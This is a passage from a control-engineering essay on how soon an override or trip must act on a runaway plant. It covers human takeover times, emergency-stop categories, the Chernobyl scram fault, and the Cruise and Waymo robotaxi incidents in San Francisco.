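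A straight-sided trace shows that the actuator reached its rate limit, but not that the limit started the oscillation. Mitchell, Kish and Seo note in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that many of the aircraft involved seem to have been prone to such oscillations before they reached the limit. A faster actuator may therefore not be enough to prevent the oscillation if the loop already has too much delay or gain.

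The operator's account can be misleading. In 1995, the captain of an Airbus A320 approaching Washington reported that the aircraft had rolled without a command. The recorder showed that the control surfaces had worked normally and that he had made 12 large side-to-side stick movements, most of them as far as the stick would go. The YF-22's pilot also thought at first that something had failed.

The recorder must sample quickly enough to show the shape of the movement. If a full swing takes 1.5 seconds, an engineer cannot tell a triangle wave from a smooth one at one sample a second.

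A live alarm has to be even faster. The Gripen had a warning for when its control surfaces reached their rate limit, but engineers had delayed all the aircraft's warnings by about a second to prevent false alarms from certain sensors. In tests that spring, pilots had found the rate-limit warning distracting and suggested changing its threshold or removing it. On the day of the accident, the pilot was already pushing the stick fully forward and the aircraft was out of control when the warning appeared.

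## Calculating how soon an intervention must come

An override strong enough to return a plant to a safe state can still come too late, because a faulty controller keeps driving the plant away from that state while people or devices notice the fault and respond. Engineers can calculate the deadline, which is the last moment at which an intervention can take effect and still succeed, and compare it with the time the intervention will need.

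The time from the start of a fault until the plant responds to an intervention has four parts. Detection lasts until a signal reveals the fault, and includes any deliberate delay, such as the one in the Gripen's warnings. Decision lasts until someone or something commands the stop, and includes any search through a checklist, as on the Lion Air flight. Actuation lasts until the switch has opened or the override's actuator has reached its full push. Effect is the time the plant then takes to respond. For example, a falling broom keeps tilting for a moment after someone starts to push it back, because the push first has to stop the fall.

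### Deadlines for an unstable plant

Suppose an unstable plant is at its operating point when the controller fails and pushes outwards with its full authority U_c:

dx/dt = a·x + U_c

x(t) = (U_c/a)·(e^(a·t) − 1)

If the override cuts the controller out, it can recover the plant from any deviation below U_o/a. The runaway reaches that limit at

t = ln(1 + U_o/U_c)/a

If the override can only oppose the controller, the limit is (U_o − U_c)/a, and the runaway reaches it at

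t = ln(U_o/U_c)/a

For a = 0.5 and U_c = 1, the deadlines are as follows.

| Override's authority U_o | Deadline for cutting the controller out | Deadline for opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 s | never works |
| 2 | 2.20 s | 1.39 s |
| 4 | 3.22 s | 2.77 s |
| 8 | 4.39 s | 4.16 s |

Doubling the override's authority from 2 to 4 extends the cut-out deadline by only about a second, because the deviation grows exponentially. Halving the plant's growth rate doubles every deadline, so with U_o = 2 it extends the cut-out deadline from 2.20 to 4.39 seconds. The table also shows that cutting the controller out matters most when the override is weak. With an authority of 8, cutting the controller out instead of opposing it extends the deadline by less than a quarter of a second.

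These deadlines apply only if the plant has no deviation when the controller fails. If it has already deviated by 1 unit, the cut-out deadline for U_o = 2 falls from 2.20 to 1.39 seconds, and the deadline for opposing falls from 1.39 to 0.58 seconds.

An intervention just before the deadline also leaves the plant far from equilibrium for a long time. With U_o = 2, if the controller is cut out after one second, the override brings the plant back in another 0.8 seconds. If it is cut out after two seconds, the return takes 3.9 seconds, and a small disturbance during that time could make recovery impossible.

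Damage may also occur well inside the recoverable region. If the plant breaks at a deviation of 1, the intervention must come within 0.81 seconds, the time the runaway takes to get there.

### When a stable plant has a deadline

For a stable plant with decay rate b, there is no point of no return, and cutting the controller out is enough to make the deviation shrink. A deadline exists only if the runaway can reach a deviation L that does damage. It gets there at

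t = −ln(1 − b·L/U_c)/b

provided that L is smaller than U_c/b, the largest deviation the controller can cause. With b = 0.5 and U_c = 1, a damage limit of 1 gives a deadline of 1.39 seconds, and a limit of 1.9 gives 6.0 seconds. The runaway never reaches a limit above 2, so an intervention can come at any time.

These deadlines can be long, as in the house with the stuck furnace valve. If damage starts at 100°F, the ordinary furnace is too weak to cause it on a 50°F day, so there is no deadline. With a furnace three times as powerful, a house that starts at 65°F and has a decay rate of 0.1 per hour reaches 100°F after 6.3 hours.

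### From a deadline to a trip threshold

A trip is an automatic stop that acts when a measurement crosses a threshold. The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for everything that happens after the crossing. If decision, actuation and effect together take T seconds, the highest threshold that still lets a cut-out save the unstable plant is

x_trip = ((U_o + U_c)/a)·e^(−a·T) − U_c/a

If the override only opposes the controller, U_o replaces U_o + U_c in the first term. With a = 0.5, U_c = 1 and U_o = 2, the thresholds are as follows.

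| Delay after the crossing | Highest threshold, cutting out | Highest threshold, opposing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3.43 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 s | 2.67 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 s | 1.64 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 s | 0.83 | none |
| 2.0 s | 0.21 | none |
| 2.5 s | none | none |

The formula holds however the fault began, because it assumes that the controller pushes with its full authority once it crosses the threshold. A controller that drifts outwards slowly crosses the threshold later than one that fails at full authority, but it can do no worse after that.

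A low threshold catches faults in time but also reacts to harmless fluctuations. Suppose that in normal operation the readings are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The trip device takes ten independent readings a second, and a single reading beyond the threshold in either direction sets it off. With a delay of one second, the threshold can be as high as 1.64, and a false trip happens about once in 25 days. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the threshold can be no higher than 0.83, and false trips happen about every 18 seconds, which makes the device useless.

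Waiting for a second reading to confirm the first reduces false trips but delays the intervention. In the example with a delay of 1.5 seconds, it adds a tenth of a second and lowers the threshold to 0.70, but false trips occur about every four minutes instead of every 18 seconds. The reduction is smaller if the errors in successive readings are correlated, as they are when a sensor drifts or sticks.

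A device can often detect the fault sooner by also watching the controller's output. If a sound controller never pushes outwards at full strength for as long as 0.3 seconds, the device can trip after 0.3 seconds of this, when the deviation is only 0.32. This doesn't help if the fault is in the actuator and the controller's output looks normal.

The acceptable number of false trips depends on their consequences. A false trip usually means lost production on a stable plant, but on an unstable plant it replaces a sound controller with the override, which is itself risky. People also stop trusting a device that trips too often, and may disable it. If no threshold is both low enough to trip in time and high enough to avoid constant false trips, the designers have to shorten the delay, improve the sensor, reduce the controller's authority or slow the plant.

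### How often a supervisor must look

A trip device may read its sensor many times a second, but a person watching several screens sees each one only occasionally, and a device on an unreliable network loses some of its readings. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out how many readings an observer can lose before it can no longer track an unstable plant's state. Their observer is a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the plant's state from a model and corrects the prediction with each noisy measurement that arrives.

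Whenever a look fails, the error in the estimate grows with the plant. If the looks are h seconds apart, a missed one multiplies the mean-square error by e^(2a·h). When each look succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, misses multiply the average by (1 − p)·e^(2a·h). The average stays bounded only if this factor is below 1, which means

p > 1 − e^(−2a·h)

For a = 0.5 and one look a second, more than 63% of the looks must succeed.

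| Time between looks | Share that must succeed (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 22% |
| 0.5 s | 39% |
| 1 s | 63% |
| 2 s | 86% |
| 4 s | 98% |

Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a plant whose deviation grows by a factor of 1.25 from one look to the next, which makes the critical share 36%. The error grew dramatically when 30% of the measurements arrived, but not when 40% did. The formula is exact for a plant with one unstable growth rate, but gives only a lower bound for a plant with several. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) calculates the exact value for a much wider class of plants.

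*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the critical share depends on how one measures the error. It is 63% for the average squared error, but the same calculation gives 39% for the average size of the error. The squared measure gives a higher figure because it puts more weight on the rare long gaps in which the error becomes very large.

Those gaps matter when stopping a runaway, because a real actuator has a limit. Suppose the supervisor leaves the unstable plant at a deviation of 0.5 after each successful look, and the available authority is 2. The deviation then passes the recoverable limit of 4 after 4.2 seconds, so four missed looks in a row make the plant unrecoverable. At one look a second and a success rate of 63%, this happens after about one successful look in 55. At 90%, it happens after one in 10,000. A success rate just above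 the critical share is therefore far too low for safe supervision. People also tend to lapse for long stretches, such as during a phone call or a nap, so a long gap is much more likely than calculated here.

The data-rate theorem sets a related limit on information. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the smallest channel capacity that can stabilise a linear plant as the sum of the logarithms of its unstable eigenvalues, which here are the factors by which deviations grow from one step to the next. For a = 0.5 that is only 0.72 bits per second, so a supervisor's observations are far more likely to come too late than to contain too little detail.

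Looking also takes effort, and people do not always choose the best interval between looks. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked people to predict a randomly changing signal when each look carried a penalty. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these would have worked better. Looking too often is safer than looking too rarely, but the participants were busy with a task that kept changing. Someone who has watched a reliable system for months has much less reason to keep looking.

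### How quickly people respond

The best data on human response times come from automated driving, where the car asks the driver to take over or the driver notices a danger. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request or the critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It therefore includes the driver's decision and movement, but includes detection only where the driver had to notice the danger unaided.

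The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, but this measures variation between group averages, not between individual drivers. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People generally took more time when they had more time, so a driver who responded slowly may have been able to respond faster. In the most urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

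Comparisons within the same study show what makes people slower or faster.

| Difference in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound as well as or instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, also found that alerts shorten takeover time by about 65%. Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers took about half a second longer in traffic, but the later analysis associates heavier traffic with shorter times.

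The average reaction time is a poor basis for a deadline, because accidents happen to drivers who take much longer. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds in a simulator experiment with 30 drivers. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, as response times often do, one takeover in 100 would take more than 4.8 seconds and one in 1,000 more than 5.6 seconds. But 30 drivers are far too few to check the slow end of the distribution, and the distribution would not cover a driver who has fallen asleep.

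The averages that Zhang and colleagues collected also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most participants knew from earlier trials what to expect. Some of the quickest responses were bad, with violent braking or steering.

Drivers also need time after they have taken over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers recommend giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds in total. In the studies it compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over and then had an average of 6.00 seconds left. Asking much earlier is not always better, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

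Some cars give their drivers far less time than this. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that the takeover request came on average 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean in the 129 studies, so a driver who relied on the request would almost always be too late.

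### When only an automatic trip is fast enough

A person can serve as the override only if a slow but plausible human response, plus the other delays, fits within the deadline. The recommended time budgets for driving suggest allowing about ten seconds for a simple, familiar action after a clear alarm, and another second for detection and for the machinery to respond. If the override is twice as strong as the controller, the cut-out deadline is 1.10/a, so these 11 seconds fit only if the growth rate a is at most about 0.1 per second.

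| Growth rate a (per second) | Doubling time | Cut-out deadline with U_o = 2·U_c | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (as in the X-29) | 0.12 s | 0.18 s | only an automatic device |
| 0.5 | 1.4 s | 2.2 s | only an automatic device |
| 0.1 | 6.9 s | 11 s | a person who is alert, practised and at the controls |
| 0.01 | 69 s | 1.8 min | a person with a short, practised procedure |
| 0.001 | 12 min | 18 min | a person who first has to find out what is wrong |

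The last column is a judgement based on driving, and people in other jobs may be slower. Braking is familiar, and the driver usually knows why it is needed. An operator facing a dozen alarms has to work out which controller has failed before choosing a switch, and Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would do this almost at once. For such a task, designers should measure how long ordinary operators take when the alarm is unexpected, and base the deadline on the slow ones.

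In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Leins and Kaspersen argue that many automated systems act too fast for people to challenge them. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had 30 minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack and correctly took it for a false alarm. They write that today's systems make decisions in milliseconds.

The deadline for intervening depends on how quickly the controlled system can cause harm, not on how quickly the controller computes. A program may recalculate a valve position every millisecond while filling a tank that takes an hour to overflow, which leaves a person most of that hour to intervene. The controller's speed matters when each decision does its damage immediately, as when a weapon fires. Even in a slow system, people can miss a deadline that seemed long enough, because they get bored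 and stop watching systems that rarely fail or because a remote supervisor has to wait for the network.

Petrov's case also shows that a person with a long deadline can check whether the alarm is true. A simple trip device acts when its threshold is reached, without such a check. Where the deadline is too short for a person, designers therefore have to make sure that the automatic action does little harm when the alarm is false.

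### When a late response is repeated

These deadlines apply to a single stop. A regulator or a content moderation team usually intervenes repeatedly, each time using reports that are already out of date. It then acts as a feedback controller with a delay, and its late corrections can create a new instability.

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) uses a mathematical model and a simulation to study an institution that punishes after a delay. In the model, a share of the population behaves in a "radical" way that pays off unless the institution punishes it, and the chance of punishment depends on how common the behaviour was some time ago. Near its balance point, the model reduces to the first delayed loop described earlier, with the same stability limit. A sharper response to the past level of radical behaviour acts like a higher gain,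 so the loop becomes unstable at a shorter delay.

The simulation had 240 agents in six loosely connected communities of 40. At each of 500 steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour, and the institution punished agents based on an alarm signal delayed by a set number of steps. Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents ignored the alarm, reactive agents responded to its latest value by a simple rule, and learning agents adjusted their choices based on past rewards and punishments. Each condition was run 50 times.

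With reactive agents, all runs were stable without a delay, and 90% were stable with a delay of two steps. With a delay of three steps, 62% ended in what Itkin calls runaway, and with eight steps, 96% did. Runs with fixed agents never ended in runaway, whatever the delay, because agents that ignore the alarm do not close the feedback loop. With learning agents, the share of runs ending in runaway rose from 10% without a delay to 66% with a delay of 20 steps.

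A run counts as a "runaway" if more than 40% of the agents were radical at any point in its second half. That is a strong word for this result, because the share of radical agents swung up and down within bounds and its average never exceeded 30%. The runaway rate also depends on the threshold. At a delay of 20 steps, the rate for reactive agents was 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%.

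Itkin concludes that learning partly protects against delay, because learning agents remember past punishment and do not exploit every quiet period. The comparison supports this for long delays, but without any delay the learning agents were less stable than the reactive ones. The reactive agents also followed only one particular rule, and in a more densely connected network, 27% of their runs ended in runaway even without a delay.

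The simulation also varied how sharply the institution responded. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the runaway rate rose from 16% for the most gradual response to 64% for the sharpest. An institution that can't shorten its delay may therefore do better with a gentler response, just as halving the gain restored stability in the delayed loop. The simulation doesn't show how much delay a real regulator could tolerate, because Itkin chose settings in which the theory predicted instability, and a step does not correspond to any particular number of days or weeks.

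## Choosing what the stop should do

A timely stop can still cause an accident. Cutting the power makes a circular saw safe within seconds, but it may make a crane drop its load. Designers must therefore decide what each actuator should do after someone presses the stop button. Their choice depends mainly on whether the plant will then stay safe without further intervention.

### What a stop can do

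IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The industrial controls manufacturer Schneider Electric describes category 0 as immediately removing power from the actuators. In category 1, the actuators keep their power until they have stopped the machine, and then lose it. In category 2, according to the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen, the machine also stops under control but keeps its power.

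Removing power doesn't depend on the controller, so it works even if the controller is at fault. But nothing then guides the machine as it comes to rest. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as possible. In a category 1 stop, it stays on the path. Other machines coast, and Schneider Electric warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has stopped.

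Suppose a conveyor moves at 2 metres per second. Friction alone slows it by 0.5 metres per second every second, and its motor can brake it four times as hard.

| Stop | Time to rest | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | 4 s | 4 m |
| Category 1, motor brakes as intended | 1 s | 1 m |
| Category 1, faulty motor runs on until a timer cuts the power after 1.5 s | 5.5 s | 7 m |

A category 1 stop is much better unless the drive is faulty, in which case it is worse. It therefore needs a timer that runs only slightly longer than a normal stop takes and then cuts the power regardless of what the controller does.

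A category 2 stop leaves a machine ready to restart, which is convenient for changing its operating mode. But a fault could also restart the machine, and wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for shutting down when there is danger.

ISO 13850 sets the principles for emergency stops, which a single person must be able to trigger by hand. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* says that almost every machine must have one, but only as a "complementary protective measure" that backs up the main safeguards.

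These categories suit machines that are safe at a standstill. For other plants, designers have three more options.

A stop can hold the controller's last output, which freezes the actuator where it is. This works for a short loss of measurements if the plant was in balance. In the tank from the windup example, freezing the valve while inflow matches the 5 litres a minute that people draw keeps the level steady until demand changes. Freezing it eight minutes after the setpoint change, when the level is on target but the valve is fully open, fills the tank's 15 litres of spare room in three minutes. An unstable plant drifts away even if the frozen output was correct. Holding therefore needs a time limit and another action to take when the limit is reached.

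A retreat uses the actuators to bring the plant to a safe state. For example, a crane lowers its load to the ground, or a car pulls over. A retreat needs working sensors and a controller that can still be trusted.

If no safe state is within reach, a fallback controller has to take over.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on whether the plant has a safe state, how long it takes to get there, and what it needs afterwards.

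| Plant | What the stop should do |
|---|---|
| Safe as soon as the actuators lose power | Remove power |
| Safe at rest, but dangerous while it coasts | Brake under power, then remove power |
| Safe only in a state it must be steered to | Retreat to that state |
| Safe only while a supply such as cooling continues | Shut down and keep the supply running |
| No safe state within reach | Pass control to a fallback controller |

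Everything the stop relies on has to last until the plant settles into a safe state. A stable plant with decay rate b takes ln(x(0)/x_s)/b to settle from a deviation x(0) to a safe deviation x_s. With b = 0.5 per second, settling from 2 to 0.1 takes 6 seconds. If the plant needs power while it settles and its battery lasts only 5 seconds, designers should treat that safe state as out of reach. The plant must also not cross a damage limit as it settles.

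Nuclear reactors need a great deal after they stop. Even when the chain reaction has ended, the radioactive products in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. The Way–Wigner formula, a textbook approximation, gives this decay heat P as a share of the earlier power P₀:

P/P₀ = 0.066·(t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2))

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. The results below are for a reactor that ran for a year at 3,200 megawatts of heat.

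| Time since shutdown | Share of earlier power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 86 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 34 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 15 MW |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 8 MW |

An hour after shutdown, the decay heat can still boil away about 55 tonnes of water per hour. Most reactors therefore need electricity to run cooling pumps after a shutdown, when they no longer generate their own. A stop that also cut power to the pumps would end the chain reaction but let the fuel overheat.

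### The test at Chernobyl

The test that destroyed Unit 4 at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 concerned this need for electricity. When a turbine tripped, the plant briefly lost power until its diesel generators started. Stein explains that the operators wanted to see whether the turbine, as it coasted down, could power the plant's equipment during that gap. They planned to reduce the reactor's power to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts, connect some of the cooling pumps to the turbine, cut off the turbine's steam and shut the reactor down.

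In this type of reactor, called an RBMK, water boiled in about 1,600 tubes that ran through a block of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, while the water absorbed some of them. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so more boiling sped up the reaction, which caused the low-power instability described earlier. At full power, other effects outweighed this effect.

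Shortly after midnight, the power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back up to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons. According to Stein, a high flow of water then removed the steam from the core and weakened the reaction, so the operators withdrew more rods. When they reduced the flow, the steam came back, and the automatic controller could barely hold the power steady.

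The operators started the test anyway. Cutting off steam to the turbine slowed the pumps it powered, and more steam formed in the core. In Stein's account, the controller's rods were too slow to catch up, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times its rated value. The reactor's cover blew off and exposed the radioactive core.

Stein concludes from this that hardware should have prevented the reactor from running at low power, and that the operators should not have been able to switch off the automatic shutdowns. The slow rods are also evidence that a stop needs enough authority and speed to counter the fastest growth it may face.

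### When the shutdown itself adds power

Stein's explanation of why the stop failed is incomplete. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, describes a serious fault in the emergency rods.

A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, the rod moved down and the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the shutdown at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core. The upper and lower halves were reacting almost independently that night, so absorption at the top did little to offset this.

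The rods also needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, because the water in their narrow channels slowed them. At that average speed, the graphite would take about three seconds to push out the water below it. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the reactor operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power came on at 01:23:43. This three-second gap fits the explanation but does not prove it. World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* adds that the rods jammed halfway down, after fuel channels had burst and moved the structure around them.

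The small model, with an unstable plant (a = 0.5) and a stop with an authority of 2, shows how much harm a reversed start can do.

| What the stop does | Largest recoverable deviation |
|---|---|
| Pushes back at once | 4.0 |
| Does nothing for one second, then pushes back | 2.4 |
| Pushes outwards with a strength of 1 for one second, then pushes back | 1.6 |

At a deviation of 2, the delayed stop would save the plant and the reversed one would lose it.

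The IAEA's advisers also changed their view of the disabled safety systems, which they had treated in 1986 as a major cause.

| Safety system | What the operators did | Advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it, with the chief engineer's approval | Did not affect the accident |
| Shutdown on low water level in the steam drums | Did not reset the trip level for the test, but left a trip at a lower level working | Would not have affected the accident |
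| Shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it, as procedures required at low power | Might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |

The last of these most directly contradicts Stein, who believed that an automatic shutdown would have saved the plant. That shutdown would have used the same faulty rods. An earlier shutdown, before the operators had withdrawn so many rods, might still have worked.

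The advisers also found that no rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though there should have been one. Stein and the advisers' own first report had both said that such a rule existed. The operators did break the rule on how many rods had to stay in the core. They probably didn't know by how much, because the computer that calculated this margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes each time. They also thought the margin was only needed for balancing the power across the core, and didn't know that it affected the reactor's stability and the shutdown.

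Experts still disagree about what started the surge. The advisers think that falling water flow probably produced some of the extra power and that the rods were probably decisive. According to a dissenting article in Nuclear Engineering International, the flow fell by only 10% during the turbine's 36-second rundown, and the automatic controller compensated without any rise in power. If that is right, the rods matter even more. The advisers leave the question open because either weakness could have destroyed the reactor.

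On Stein's account, designers need stronger, faster rods and shutdowns that nobody can bypass. By the 1992 findings, a stop must also push in the right direction from its first movement, in every state the plant can reach. At Chernobyl, whether it did so depended on where the operators had left the rods, because the same rods controlled the power in normal operation and shut the reactor down in an emergency. Most were withdrawn so far that even well-designed rods would have been slow to take effect.

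Work on the remaining RBMK reactors began immediately after the accident, before either account appeared. According to the advisers' report, the changes included a faster shutdown system, a two-key requirement for bypassing it, up to 90 extra fixed absorbers in the core to weaken the steam feedback, and a control-room display of the rod margin.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

The obvious safe state for a driverless car is standing still at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car operated by Cruise injured a pedestrian while trying to reach that state.

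A human-driven car hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked too late. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next from the investigation reports Cruise commissioned.

| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car is moving at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
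| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and Fortune (2024) reports that she was severely injured. Without the wheel slip, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

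The car was pulling over to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over protects the car and other traffic from a rear-end collision. It was the wrong action here because a pedestrian was under the car, and the car was no longer tracking the pedestrian as it had been moments before. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a test for broken parts would not have revealed the problem.

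The car had already reached a safer state when it stopped, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that it should not have done so without at least an override from the remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds, so the delay would have been minor compared with the possible harm. A fixed pause would be a weaker safeguard, because the car could move again even if nobody had looked.

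### The Waymo cars that waited

Waiting for a person caused a different problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 driverless cars in the Bay Area.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. World Journal's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says that Waymo reported 1,593 stoppages to its regulator.

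One car waiting at an intersection for a minute is a nuisance, but a blackout makes many cars request help at once from the same staff. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people were on duty for Waymo's entire fleet at any time. If 400 cars send requests at about the same time and each request takes a minute, the last car waits almost six minutes. The waiting cars also block each other, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, and this is hard to sort out if the remote system treats every car as independent.

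The stopped cars also delayed emergency responders. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. A city supervisor quoted in SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) said that stalled cars had also obstructed emergency vehicles on their way to the substation. If so, the cars may have helped prolong the blackout that caused them to stop.

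Waymo blames the backlog, while CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, leaving 63 of them stopped in intersections. Both may have happened. More staff would shorten a backlog, but a car with no connection needs a safe action it can take alone.

Whether a stopped car should wait for a person before moving depends on the evidence that moving is safe. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until a person has checked around and under it, as the Cruise car should have done. If a car has hit nothing and can see a clear path, it should leave the intersection and park even if nobody answers, as many of the Waymo cars should have done.

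Stopping a whole fleet also requires coordination. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, which kept them from blocking the streets all at once.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. That fixes one trigger, but other unusual conditions can still stop many cars at once. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November 2026, Waymo paused its service again when several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars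 could handle an earthquake (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

### Finding a bad stop before it is needed

The most direct check is to trigger the stop from many states, in a simulator if the real plant is too dangerous, and watch how the plant first responds. The states should include the edges of the operating range and combinations of conditions that are against the rules, because operators may end up there anyway. If the deviation at first grows faster with the stop than without it, the stop is initially pushing the plant the wrong way, as Chernobyl's did. Timing the whole stop shows whether it finishes before the plant's deadline.

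The team should also test the stop with a wrong diagnosis. A driverless car's designers could simulate a collision that leaves a person under the car, label it a side impact and see whether the car moves. If one plausible mistake makes the stop dangerous, the stop needs another source of evidence or a person's permission.

Cutting off electricity, air pressure, measurements and the network one at a time shows where each actuator goes after each loss. Cutting them all off together better simulates a fire or an earthquake. If the safe state depends on a supply, the test has to last as long as that supply would be needed. For example, a one-hour test of a reactor's backup cooling could miss that its fuel runs out on the second day.

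For a fleet, the team should try stopping every unit at once and record how many people and how much space the stop requires. It should also ask the people who will find the stopped machines to try moving one. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that emergency workers can disengage a Waymo car's driving system and move the car themselves. During the blackout, however, a city emergency worker who phoned the company spent nearly an hour on hold.

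These checks help only if someone acts on the results. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had the same type of reactor as Chernobyl, found that inserting the rods could increase the reactor's power. The IAEA's advisers report that the chief design engineer told the other plants and promised design changes, but made none. They also report that the plants never adopted the limits he recommended on withdrawing rods. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. When a check finds such a fault, the operator should keep the plant out of the states where the stop does harm, with an interlock if possible, until engineers have fixed the fault.

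## Handing over control and keeping the override independent

When a plant has no safe state it can reach, a fallback controller has to take over. The handover can disturb the plant, and the fault that disabled the main controller may have disabled the fallback too.

### Handing over without a jump

Suppose an operator is running the tank from the windup example by hand. People now draw 7 litres a minute instead of 5, the operator has set the valve to match, and the level is on target. The automatic controller is in standby with a running total of zero, so it still commands an inflow of 5. If the operator switches it on, the inflow drops at once from 7 to 5, and the level falls 4.6 litres below target before the controller catches up.

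Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the standby controller tracks the active one. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer* describes feeding the active controller's output into a tracking input on the standby controller, so that the two outputs agree at the switch. In the tank, the standby controller would raise its running total to 40 litre-minutes, making its output 5 + 0.05·40 = 7, so the valve would not move. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, compares the mismatch to the one that arises when an actuator reaches its limit, so the same tracking input can also limit windup.

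Brian Hrankowsky, an engineer whose question appears in McMillan's column, writes that nearly everyone in his plants also expects the setpoint to match the current measurement when a loop returns to automatic. The controller then starts with no error to correct. But if the level was 10 litres low at that moment, the controller will hold it there until someone changes the setpoint.

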